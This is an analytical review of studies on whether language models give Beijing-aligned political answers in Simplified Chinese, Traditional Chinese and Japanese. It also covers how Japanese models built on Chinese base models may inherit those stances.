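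In Simplified characters, ChatGPT wrote mainly about the language, religion and music of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China, and ended by mentioning tense relations with the Han majority. The Traditional version described surveillance, camps and genocide.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the answers on four measures. They counted refusals and used a sentiment model to judge how opinionated the answers were. They also trained a classifier to tell Baidu Baike, a censored mainland encyclopedia, from Chinese Wikipedia, and used it to label answers as censored or uncensored. Finally, they measured how closely each subject was associated with positive and negative adjectives. The table counts the models with a statistically significant difference between the scripts:

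| Measure | Models with a difference on sensitive subjects | Of these, models with no difference on ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, in either direction | 6 of 7 | 5 |
| More opinionated in Traditional | 4 of 7 | 2 |
| More often labelled censored in Simplified | 4 of 7 | 3 |
| Stronger association with adjectives in Traditional | 3 of 7 | 1 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models have a censorship bias, but these numbers don't justify so strong a conclusion. They count a difference in refusals in either direction as evidence, but five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters. The classifier's results for the two Claude models were also the opposite of what a censorship bias would predict. It labelled almost none of their Simplified answers as censored but a substantial share of their Traditional ones. Where a model also treats ordinary nouns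 differently in the two scripts, censorship is unlikely to be the whole reason.

The results for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models are more persuasive. All three gave more censored-looking answers in Simplified characters on sensitive subjects, but showed no significant difference on ordinary nouns. The researchers also found text from 325 of 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules in Common Crawl, the public web archive used to build FineWeb-2. Models trained on such archives could easily have learned to associate Simplified characters with censored writing.

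Ahmed and colleagues also asked questions in English and told the models which script to answer in. Six of the seven models were still more opinionated in Traditional characters, although both Gemini models showed a difference on ordinary nouns too. The provenance view would predict this effect, because once a model has written a few Simplified characters, they become a cue for the rest of the answer.

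An older study, *Unveiling Language-Driven Political Stances in Large Language Models* (Lin and Fan, 2024), found a similar pattern in small models. It tested eight models with at most 9 billion parameters on 20 questions about China and Taiwan. Seven gave answers that matched Beijing's position more often in Simplified than in Traditional characters, and the eighth, Llama 3.1, did so equally often in both.

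The largest differences were in Chinese models. GLM-4's answers matched Beijing's position on 60% of the questions in Simplified characters, 40% in Traditional characters and 15% in English. For Qwen2, the figures were 75%, 55% and 45%. For most of the other models, the difference between the two scripts was one or two questions. Lin and Fan had the questions translated into Simplified Chinese, not converted character by character, so small differences in wording may have contributed to these results.

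The choice of model affects answers more than script does. Bolt and Qwen differ by 0.65 on the same statements in Traditional characters, more than the script gap in either model. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* similarly reports that refusals depended more on whether a model came from China than on whether the question was in Chinese or English.

### Cases where script makes little difference

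Traditional characters do not reliably produce Taiwanese usage, so models do not get everything about a text's source from its script. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models definitions of 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, and asked for the names. A pineapple, for example, is *boluo* on the mainland and *fengli* in Taiwan. All but one of the models were more often correct in Simplified characters. They were more likely to give the other side's word when the question was in Traditional characters, which meant giving the mainland word.

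Lyu and colleagues think a shortage of Taiwanese terms in the training data is part of the reason. This is consistent with the mixture formula. A model may identify a text as Taiwanese but be unable to predict what a Taiwanese writer would say next, so it relies on what it learned from other sources. It can then produce Mainland vocabulary in Traditional characters.

Their second test is harder to explain this way. They gave the models lists of ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names and asked whom to hire, and most models favoured the Taiwanese names. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to preferences for particular characters and to the way the tokenizers split the names. Some differences in how models respond to Simplified and Traditional text may therefore come from individual tokens rather than from any inference about the text's source.

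*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 models on 2,607 multiple-choice questions about slang, idioms and manners in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In the model examined most closely, script clearly affected internal representations. Converting informal Hong Kong expressions to Simplified characters reduced the distance between their representations and those of the other regions' expressions from 1.215 to 0.75. Converting them and also rewriting them in formal standard Chinese reduced it to 0.11.

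Yet converting between the scripts had "only marginal downstream impact" on accuracy. The average scores by region also don't match the division between scripts. Taiwan, which uses Traditional characters, had the highest at 60.9%, and Singapore, which uses Simplified, had the lowest at 31.5%. Malaysia, which also uses Simplified, scored 54.2%.

This fits the provenance view better than it may seem to. A slang word used in Taipei means the same thing whichever script a question is in, so changing its answer with the script would not make a model more accurate. The same is true of a question about whether Japan is a country. Script should matter where writers in the two scripts disagree, most clearly on Taiwan's status. *RegioZH* does show that a model can represent a sentence very differently in the two scripts and still choose the same option.

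### A source, or just different tokens?

The script gap could also come from the tokens themselves. 台湾 and 台灣 normally have separate embeddings, and each could reflect the politics of the texts it mostly appears in. The model would then answer differently in the two scripts without inferring the text's source. All the comparisons above change both the cue and the tokens, so a gap alone doesn't show which is responsible.

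In another test, Ko rewrote the 16 pairs about Taiwan's status to call Taiwan "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", a name its government uses and Beijing rejects, and to refer to the mainland state by its full name. In Simplified characters, Bolt had accepted 台湾是中华人民共和国的一部分 ("Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China") with a probability of 0.91. With the longer name for Taiwan, 中华民国(台湾)是中华人民共和国的一部分, the probability fell to 0.23.

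The second sentence contains every character of the first, in the same script. If Bolt's yes to the first came only from the embeddings of those characters, it should have answered yes to the second too. Ko suggests that the longer name may signal a Taiwanese source, as Traditional characters do, or that Bolt may have learned "Taiwan is part of China" as a fixed phrase, which the longer name breaks up. Mainland writers have little reason to say that the Republic of China is part of the People's Republic, since they consider the Republic of China to have ceased to exist in 1949.

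That example is an extreme case. Over all 16 pairs, the new wording raised Bolt's Simplified score by only 0.19, from +0.05 to +0.24. It raised the Traditional score almost as much, so the script gap remained at 0.49. One cue from Taiwan evidently does not cancel the effect of a sentence full of Simplified characters.

The converted sentences contain some conflicting cues because the program left Taiwanese vocabulary unchanged. For example, the control about New Zealand calls the country 纽西兰, the Taiwanese name in Simplified characters, while a mainland writer would use 新西兰. If models respond to vocabulary as well as script, natural mainland wording might produce a larger gap than the one Ko measured.

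### Why kana should keep Japanese answers Japanese

The two explanations predict different results in Japanese. If the mainland's position is attached to tokens such as 台湾 and 独立, which Japanese shares with Simplified Chinese, some of that position should appear in Japanese answers. If the model instead responds to signs of where a text comes from, the position should mostly be absent, because almost every Japanese sentence contains kana, which are a much stronger sign of the source than the choice between 湾 and 灣.

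A single kana can show that a text is almost certainly Japanese, even if most text containing the preceding word comes from the mainland. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 台湾 appears nine times in mainland text for every time it appears in Japanese text. Suppose also that the next character is the Japanese particle は in 30% of the Japanese cases and in one in 100,000 of the mainland ones. After 台湾は, the odds of a mainland source are 9 × 0.00001 / 0.3, or about 1 to 3,300.

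Even without kana, words with distinctively Japanese forms, such as 主権 ("sovereignty") and 経済 ("economy"), identify a text as Japanese. But a short phrase such as 台湾独立 ("Taiwan independence") could be Japanese or Simplified Chinese. The provenance view therefore predicts that mainland Chinese positions, if they appear in Japanese at all, will be most common in response to headlines, search terms and other short strings of kanji that leave the source unclear.

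Kana would also give little protection against Japanese text from mainland China, such as the articles that the *People's Daily* publishes online in Japanese. A model could learn to recognise such articles by phrases that Japanese newspapers rarely use, and a user who included those phrases in a question might get an answer that takes the articles' stance. The stance would then carry over through the wording and the publisher, not through the characters that the two languages share.

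Another test is to write 台灣 and 獨立, the old character forms, in an otherwise modern Japanese sentence. This swaps tokens shared with Simplified Chinese for tokens shared with Traditional Chinese. If stances follow tokens, the model's answer should move towards the Taiwanese position. If stances follow provenance, any change should reflect the kinds of Japanese text that use old forms, such as books from before the postwar reform, because the kana still mark the sentence as Japanese.

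Some early evidence suggests that Japanese answers differ from Chinese ones. 陳 (2026), in *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中*, reports a Japanese institute's finding that nine models agreed with Beijing in 16.8% of answers in Japanese, 21.6% in English and 33.8% in Chinese. However, the models cited web pages and may have found different sources in each language.

Like the comparisons of the two scripts, those figures are gaps and don't measure transfer. The provenance view predicts that training a model on mainland political text in Simplified characters would change its stances most in Simplified Chinese and less in Traditional Chinese. Its stances in Japanese should change very little, and no more than in Korean, even though Japanese shares many characters with the training text.

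## The view that reused models and training data explain Chinese positions in Japanese systems

On this view, a Japanese chatbot can give Beijing's position on Taiwan because its developer started from a Chinese model that already gave that position, and the shared characters are a coincidence. A Korean or Polish chatbot built on the same model would give the same positions, although neither language is written in Han characters today.

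### How a Chinese model becomes a Japanese product

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many Japanese companies download one and adapt it. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, found 19 adapted models that six companies in Japan had released by the end of July 2025. The first, rinna's nekomata-7b, came out in December 2023, four months after its base model, Alibaba's Qwen-7B. Eleven came out in the first seven months of 2025. All 19 derive from Qwen, and three also draw on DeepSeek's R1. Qwen is popular because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use.

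The 19 models had about 133,500 downloads by August 2025, but the list leaves out compressed copies, systems that companies run only internally, and some public models. For example, a leaderboard by Swallow LLM, a Tokyo research team's project, includes a Qwen-based model from ELYZA, a company missing from the list.

Buyers may not know where a model comes from. Japanese government projects have registered some of the 19 as "domestic base models", a label that Ito and Takaguchi think should be treated with caution. In March 2026, Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 as part of GENIAC, a government programme to support Japanese AI. According to the news site Coinlive, Rakuten credited the open-source community without naming a base model, but the model's configuration file contains the name "deepseek_v3". The name shows only that the model has the same architecture as DeepSeek V3, but both models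 also have 671 billion parameters, so DeepSeek V3 is the likely starting point.

Adaptation usually begins with further pretraining on Japanese text. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, did this with an American model, Meta's Llama 2. They added 11,176 Japanese tokens to its vocabulary and set each new token's embedding to the average of the embeddings for the pieces into which Llama 2 had previously split it. They then trained the model on about 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese and the rest English, which they included to stop the model from forgetting what it knew. This was about 5% of the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2 originally.

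The resulting models, called Swallow, scored about 7 points higher than Llama 2 on Japanese tasks and 2 to 5 points lower on English ones, so they kept most of the original model's ability. If political positions persist to the same degree, a Chinese base model trained the same way should keep many of its own, but this experiment did not measure political positions.

The next step, instruction tuning on example answers, could replace a political refusal with an ordinary answer if the examples include politics. Japanese companies rarely publish the details of this tuning.

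Which version of a model a developer starts from may matter as much. Alibaba releases both raw models and versions tuned for chat, and a model learns most of its refusals during that tuning. Nekomata-7b started from a raw model, while another model on the list, from the company ABEJA, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat version.

### What the base models bring with them

Since August 2023, China has required AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to undermine national unity. A technical standard from February 2024 extended this to training data. Developers must reject a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, and cannot use material that the government blocks, including Wikipedia. Under a newer standard, in effect since November 2025, companies must submit a test of 2,000 questions. The model must refuse or stay within official limits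 on at least 90% of them, and refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The rules do not cover models that foreigners download, but developers probably have little reason to train a separate version for export.

The effects are visible in English. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a think tank in Slovakia, reports a test of four Chinese models in April 2026. It put the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan to each model, in English and then in Mandarin. The questions ranged from food to human rights and foreign policy. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far it strayed from the country in question into material about China. The table gives the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics:

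| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

The English column matters most here because English has no Han characters. When asked in English how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon moved on to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. A Chinese model can evidently express official positions in another language without a shared script. Language still makes a difference for three of the four models, which had higher rates in Mandarin.

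Qwen, the usual base for Japanese derivatives, looks the mildest in Mandarin. But on each country's policy towards Taiwan, its rate in English was 86%, the highest of the four models. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. A low average can therefore hide a strong position on the subject that matters most to a Japanese user.

CEIAS asked each question once through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to different hosts. Some hosts may add their own instructions, so the same models could behave differently when a Japanese company downloads and runs them.

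Evidence from inside a downloadable model is therefore useful. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (February 2026). They trained a crosscoder, a program that describes the internal states of both models as combinations of features. Each feature is a direction in those states, and it often corresponds to a recognisable subject or behaviour. They reserved some features for each model alone so that the crosscoder would pick out differences between the models.

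One of Qwen's features controlled its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Unmodified Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made the model produce propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. Across 30 prompts, changing the feature had a strong effect in Qwen, while the same intervention had almost no effect in Llama. The researchers also found separate features for Taiwan's sovereignty and Hong Kong's status, but only in some training runs.

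A company that downloads Qwen3-8B also gets these directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar Party-alignment feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen3-8B on answers from a larger model, R1-0528. This is consistent with inheritance from Qwen3-8B, but the researchers make no claim about where the features came from. The feature could also have come from the larger model. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that R1-0528 gave more stock official answers than the original R1.

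A base model from elsewhere isn't neutral either. Llama had a feature of its own for American exceptionalism.

### Twenty-five models and 300 questions

Ito and Takaguchi tested whether Japanese derivatives keep their base models' political behaviour. They took 300 questions from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to help developers meet the official requirements. The questions concern overthrowing the state, harming national security or China's image, and separatism. The researchers put them to 17 Chinese models, four Llama models and four Qwen derivatives from three unnamed Japanese companies.

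A program then searched the answers for two lists of phrases. One list indicated refusal, such as 无法回答 ("cannot answer"). The other indicated reservation, such as 作为AI语言模型 ("as an AI language model"). The table gives the share of answers with a phrase from either list. The row for Qwen is a simple average of the published figures:

| Models | Number | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
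| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0–67.0% |
| Qwen models among these | 9 | 54.2% | 29.7–67.0% |
| Japanese derivatives | 4 | 11.7% | 0–35.7% |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 0–21.3% |

The averages for the derivatives and for Llama are not very informative. Two derivatives had refusal rates of zero, one had 11% and one had 35.7%. Almost all of Llama's average comes from one model, Llama 2 13B, which refused about twice as often as the 11% derivative. A refusal rate alone therefore can't show that a model's behaviour came from China. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also found that Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek R1, refused politically sensitive prompts with very little harmful intent.

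The questions add to this problem. One is about how to use false information and inflammatory language to win support for Uyghur independence. A cautious American company might also train its model to refuse that question, whatever the company's views on Xinjiang.

The text of the derivatives' answers is more convincing evidence. Asked about supporting divisive actions within Taiwan's democratic movement, the 11% model cited the Chinese constitution and called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China". The 35.7% model called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. A Japanese company is unlikely to have written training examples like these for its own customers, so inheritance from Qwen is by far the most plausible explanation.

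The quoted passages contain no apology or refusal, and a keyword search could easily miss answers like them. Refusals are also a small part of how some Chinese models handle politics. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) found that DeepSeek blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics outright, but often altered or left out information in its final answers. A score of zero therefore does not prove that a derivative has lost its base model's positions. However, Ito and Takaguchi read individual answers from their two zero-scoring derivatives and found much less political content.

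They could not explain why two derivatives kept so much more than the others, since all four had been further pretrained on Japanese text. The companies may have started from different versions of Qwen, raw or tuned for chat, or used different instruction-tuning examples.

For Japanese users, the most important limitation is that Ito and Takaguchi asked every question in Simplified Chinese and told the models to answer in Chinese. Their results show that some Japanese companies' models still behaved like Qwen in Chinese, but do not show that Chinese positions had carried over into Japanese. Japanese training may have changed the models' Japanese answers while leaving their Chinese ones mostly unchanged. If models use script as a cue to a text's origin, Simplified characters were also the most likely to bring out any remaining mainland positions.

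### Text written by Chinese models

A developer can avoid Chinese base models and still train on text those models wrote. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, because this costs much less than paying people to write them. The Japanese company Lightblue built one of the 19 derivatives on an Alibaba Qwen model that had already been trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, so the derivative's positions could have come from either company. Even Nvidia's Bolt, whose answers about Taiwan changed with the script, was trained partly on data from Chinese models.

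Model-generated text can also enter training data by accident. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. But some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its model may have learned from them. Japanese developers could likewise collect Chinese models' answers from Japanese web pages by accident.

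Kana are less of a problem for this explanation than for the others. If a Chinese model writes about Taiwan in Japanese, the text has Japanese grammar and word forms and plenty of kana. A new model trained on this text would learn the position directly from Japanese, without transferring anything from Chinese. Removing Simplified Chinese text from the training data would not prevent this.

Training on text generated by a Chinese model could plausibly change a Japanese model's political stance, but how much depends on what the developer asks the Chinese model to write. General conversations are more likely to mention Taiwan than solutions to mathematics problems are. None of these sources measured this effect.

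### A Japanese model built on Kimi

The closest thing to a 2026 test of a derivative model in Japanese comes from its developer, the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Sakana built its Namazu model on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further on Sakana's own data, partly to reduce refusals on certain topics and bias in the answers.

Sakana AI reports that this raised the score on FairPoliticsQA from 34.1% for Kimi to 56.3% for Namazu. The test measures whether answers avoid leaning towards the values of any one country, and the company lists it among its measures of performance in Japanese and Japanese contexts. Kimi's answers also agreed with Beijing at a high rate in the Japanese institute's comparison that 陳 describes. These results suggest that a Chinese base model can bring political problems into a Japanese product, and that further training can reduce them without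 removing them.

Sakana AI wrote the test itself and gives only a total for the remaining failures, without showing how many favour China. The total could include answers that lean towards Japan or the United States. A stronger study would put the same political statements, in Japanese, to several derivatives and their base models, and report which way each answer leans.

### Telling inheritance from script

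Reuse explains how a position gets from Qwen to a Japanese product, but not why Qwen expresses it in Japanese. Alibaba may have included Japanese examples when it trained Qwen to handle politics. Or it may have trained mostly in Chinese, and the effect may have spread to Japanese through shared meaning or shared tokens. In that case, script could still have played a part before the model was reused. Ruling out script therefore also requires evidence about the base model, such as equally strong positions in Japanese and Korean.

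A simple first check is to ask a derivative and its base model the same questions in Japanese. If the derivative inherited its positions from the base, the base should already give them. Any position found only in the derivative must come from later training, such as training on text from another Chinese model.

Some Japanese developers have built on more than one base model, which allows another comparison. In February 2026, Swallow LLM (2026) released Qwen3 Swallow, which it compares with its own earlier model built on Llama 3.1. If Beijing's positions appeared in Japanese only in the Qwen version, that would support the view that they were inherited from Qwen. But the result would not be decisive, because the two versions also differ in their tokenizers and in their training after the base model.

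A cleaner experiment would give a Chinese and a non-Chinese base model the same tokenizer, so that Chinese and Japanese share the same tokens in both, then train both on the same Japanese text. If only the model with the Chinese base gave answers favoring Beijing's position, token overlap alone would not be enough to produce that position. The overlap might still have helped the position transfer from Chinese to Japanese, so the test should also include Korean.

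Researchers can test the effect of training on generated text with an existing pair of models. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training a Llama model on R1's answers, and the distilled model splits text into tokens in essentially the same way as the original. If the distilled model agrees with Beijing more than the original does, and the increase is similar in Japanese, Korean and English, R1's answers would be a better explanation than shared characters.

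## What models answer in Japanese on questions that divide East Asia

If shared tokens carry stances, a model's Japanese answers should resemble its Chinese answers more than its Korean answers do. The meaning view predicts no such difference, and the provenance view predicts that Japanese answers will mostly differ from those in both other languages. A few studies have tested models in Japanese on disputed political questions, though the most relevant one is small.

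### Four disputes in four languages

Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked five models in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English about four disputes. Two are over islands. Japan controls the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, which China claims, and South Korea controls Dokdo or Takeshima, which Japan claims. The third is whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history. The fourth concerns the "comfort women", Korean women whom Japan forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War.

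The models were Bllossom from South Korea, Qwen1.5 from China, a 2024 model from Rakuten in Japan, and Llama 3 and GPT-4 from the United States. Each dispute came in four forms: an open question, a request to judge as a historian would, a true-or-false statement and a choice between two countries. People then recorded which country's side each answer took, if any. That makes 20 answers per dispute in each language. The table counts those on the two disputes that involve China:

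| Language | Senkaku: China's side | Senkaku: Japan's side | Goguryeo: China's side | Goguryeo: Korea's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Korean | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Japanese | 8 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| English | 1 | 11 | 0 | 14 |

The models took China's side in 17 of 40 answers in Chinese, 15 in Korean, 12 in Japanese and one in English. Korean answers favoured China slightly more often than Japanese ones, although Korean has no Han characters in everyday use, so the gap between Japanese and English can't simply be credited to shared characters. The differences among the three Asian languages are too small to mean much, but they give no sign that the shared script moves Japanese answers further towards China's side.

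The answers about Dokdo are similar. In Japanese, the models sided with Korea nine times and with Japan only twice. Modern Korean and Japanese do not share a script, so models can evidently take a neighbour's side in Japanese without shared characters.

Across the four disputes, the Chinese answer fell into the same category as the Japanese answer to the same question in 45 of 80 cases. It matched the Korean and English answers in 49 cases each.

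Many of these answers are too unstable to count as stances. On the Senkaku Islands, four of the five models contradicted themselves in Japanese, taking one country's side on the true-or-false statement and the other's when they had to choose a country. The fifth, GPT-4, sided with Japan both times, as it did in English, but chose China when asked in Chinese. The true-or-false statements also had no reversed versions. The Goguryeo statement was that its legacy belongs to China, so a model that tends to answer "true" would look pro-Chinese.

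Kim and Kim also asked 70 factual questions about "your country", such as its name and its dialling code. When asked in Japanese, Qwen1.5 gave the correct answer for Japan 47% of the time and for China only 11%. It gave China's answer 13% of the time in Korean and 9% in English. An automated marker counted more Chinese answers (26% in Japanese, 24% in Korean and 14% in English), but the Japanese and Korean rates were still close. A Chinese model that reads a question in Japanese seems to treat the asker's country as Japan, as the provenance view predicts.

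### Fourteen topics in sixteen languages

The models in that study are old, and four of the five are small. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of 11 recent models in 16 languages, including Chinese and Japanese but not Korean. It covers 14 general topics, such as immigration, democracy and public transport, but no territorial disputes.

For each model, language and topic, the researchers requested ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral ones. They converted every passage to a vector x and fitted a vector β that separates the passages in favour from those against. Each neutral passage then gets a score:

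s(x) = 2σ(x · β) − 1

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score near +1 means the supposedly neutral passage reads like the model's own case in favour, and a score near −1 means it reads like the case against.

Only 12% of the total variation in these scores was systematic. Language accounted for 62% of that systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. The other 88% of the total came from differences between individual passages, mostly because each passage answered a differently worded prompt.

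Amayuelas and colleagues publish the average score for every language and topic, relative to the other languages. Across the 14 topics, the correlation between Chinese and Japanese is 0.35, compared with −0.01 between Chinese and English. Some pairs that don't share a script have similar correlations, with 0.39 for Chinese and Greek, 0.33 for Japanese and Spanish, and 0.32 for Japanese and Greek, so the Chinese-Japanese figure doesn't by itself suggest a special connection. With only 14 topics, the true correlation between Chinese and Japanese could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

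Vietnamese is the closest thing to a substitute for Korean here, since it has many Chinese loanwords but uses Latin letters. Its correlation with Chinese is −0.10. Taken alone, this would favour script over vocabulary as the explanation, but the estimate is just as imprecise.

The largest gap between Chinese and Japanese was on democracy. Neutral passages in Japanese leaned much further towards the case against democracy than the average across languages (−0.96), while those in Chinese were close to the average (+0.05). It seems unlikely that a stance from mainland text produced this gap. The wording of the Japanese prompts may be responsible, because the researchers used only one translation for each language.

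Similar scores also need not mean similar positions. The model writes its own cases for and against in each language, and its case against immigration in Chinese may differ from its case in Japanese. Two neutral passages could each fall halfway between the two cases in their own language and still disagree with each other.

### Newer models on the Senkaku Islands

More recent evidence on the Senkaku Islands themselves comes from AI Roundtable, a public polling tool from the company Opper. Asked in Japanese which country the islands belong to, models cast 32 of 33 votes for Japan. Agreement fell to 23 of 33 for the stronger statement that the islands are inherently Japanese and not Chinese. In a separate session on which country owns the islands, all six models, including DeepSeek V4 and a Qwen model, chose Japan.

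The Chinese models that assign the Senkaku Islands to Japan give little sign of Chinese stances leaking into their Japanese answers. But this is not a careful test. The question uses the islands' Japanese name, 尖閣諸島, which suggests a Japanese source, and several models explained their votes in English. Some misread the question entirely. Llama 4 Scout discussed Okinawa, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered as if the question were about someone called Kobayashi.

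In the comparison that 陳 reports, the Japanese institute also found less agreement with Beijing in Japanese than in Chinese, and slightly less than in English. *AnswerCarefullyデータセットの拡張*, by 鈴木, 高橋 and Su Myat Noe, describes an extension to a Japanese safety test set that may lead to better tests. It adds "regionally delicate issues", on which views differ between regions or cultures and a model should avoid a one-sided answer.

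The four-dispute study does not cover the Nanjing Massacre or the Yasukuni Shrine, which honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. The two would make a useful comparison because the shrine's name, 靖国神社, is identical in Japanese and Simplified Chinese, while the usual names for the massacre, 南京大虐殺 in Japanese and 南京大屠杀 in Simplified Chinese, differ in their last two characters.

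Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, in *This Land is Your, My Land*, tested models on territorial disputes in the claimants' languages. For a comparison outside East Asia, an earlier version, *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), reports that GPT-4, when asked plainly, assigned Crimea to Russia in Russian and to Ukraine in Ukrainian. It did so even though the two languages are closely related, share the Cyrillic script and have much more in common than Chinese and Japanese do. When the researchers asked it to reason from the area's population, the two answers swapped.

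### Why a control language matters

Asking a question in a language other than English can change a model's answer. The model may interpret the question less accurately, or its developer may have done less safety training in that language. A shift in Japanese would therefore be little evidence that Han script matters unless answers shifted less in a language that doesn't use it.

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* corrects for models' tendency to agree with the statements they are given. It covers seven subjects of tension between the United States and China, including Taiwan and the South China Sea, and scores answers from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). Every statement has a reversed version, so a model that agrees with everything scores zero. For example, one statement is that a formal US commitment to defend Taiwan would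 do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the reversed version is that it would do more to undermine stability. The European model Mistral Small agreed with statements more than any other model did, but its net score was only +0.05.

All 11 models' answers shifted towards China in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points compared with English. In Portuguese, whose speakers have no direct part in the dispute, the average shift was 0.12 points in the same direction, and only eight models moved that way. So about 0.72 points of the Mandarin shift are specific to that language and not a general effect of switching from English.

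The study includes neither Japanese nor Korean. For the question of shared characters, Korean would be a better control than Portuguese. If s is a model's score in each language, the effect to look for is

(s_ja − s_en) − (s_ko − s_en) = s_ja − s_ko

English cancels out of the calculation, leaving the difference between Japanese and Korean. Kim and Kim's Senkaku answers allow a rough version of it. The share of answers that took China's side minus the share that took Japan's is 0.30 in Korean and zero in Japanese. Japanese minus Korean is therefore −0.30, whereas it would be positive if shared characters carried Chinese stances into Japanese.

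### How far answers in Chinese differ from answers in English

A leak into Japanese needs a distinctive stance in Chinese to begin with. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found one in realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a report or a letter to one's boss. They chose 60 issues from American and Chinese news and gave each of four models 36,000 prompts in English and Simplified Chinese. Another model then labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative about the issue. The table gives the percentage of positive texts minus the percentage of negative ones:

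| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models were much more positive about the Chinese issues when writing in Chinese. The US issues are a partial control. The two American models also became more positive about those, so a little of their shift on the Chinese issues may just be a more positive style in Chinese, while the two Chinese models became more negative about them. However, a positive text is not always positive about the country, since one of the "US" issues is China's report on human rights in the United States.

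Lim and Röttger also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the whole distribution of labels changed. The average was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models. Language mattered most on issues about China, while the model's origin mattered more on issues about the United States. Llama is American, but its balance still improved by 17 points in Chinese, so a model doesn't need a Chinese developer to have a stance in Chinese that could carry over into Japanese.

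Models' answers in Chinese also differ from their answers in English when the Chinese is written in traditional characters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested 17 models with ten prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty in Traditional Chinese and English, and 15 were inconsistent between the two languages.

### Shared neurons

Chinese and Japanese look unusually close inside a model. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* reports a neuron overlap of 0.644 between the two languages in Llama 3, compared with 0.505 between Chinese and English. In Mistral, the figures are 0.700 and 0.480.

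The researchers recorded how often each neuron was active (had a value above zero) on 2,000 sentences with translations in every language. To compare two languages, they kept the neurons that were among the most frequently active in both and measured similarity as the cosine between the two languages' frequencies for those neurons.

The 0.644 compares how often the neurons common to Chinese and Japanese are active in each language. It doesn't mean that the two languages have 64% of their neurons in common. The published values also seem to be on a different scale from an ordinary cosine. Frequencies cannot be negative, and these neurons are all active often, so every pair of languages should score well above zero. Yet the table for Llama 3 goes down to exactly 0.000, for Swahili and Spanish. The researchers may have stretched the values to fill the range from 0 to 1, and they describe the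 measure as "qualitative but not quantitative".

A neuron active in both languages may respond to a shared token, formal vocabulary or a subject such as geography, rather than to a position on Taiwan. The same neurons can also contribute to opposite answers in the two languages, because a later layer can combine their values with evidence from kana that the text is Japanese. The measure averages over ordinary sentences, so it could stay high even if the model completely separated the two languages on the few subjects where their writers disagree.

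The European languages give a rough check on whether high neuron similarity goes with similar politics. French and Spanish have a neuron similarity of 0.726 in Llama 3, higher than Chinese and Japanese, but their neutral scores in Amayuelas and colleagues' study have a correlation of about −0.01. Spanish and Portuguese, the most similar pair in the neuron table at 0.838, have a correlation of 0.37, almost the same as Chinese and Japanese. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

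### What answers alone can establish

All these studies observe finished models. They can show how often a Japanese user would encounter Beijing's position, and whether answers in Japanese resemble those in Chinese enough to need explaining. So far the resemblance looks modest and no greater than that between Korean and Chinese answers. This counts against stances carrying over so strongly that Japanese answers would simply copy Chinese ones.

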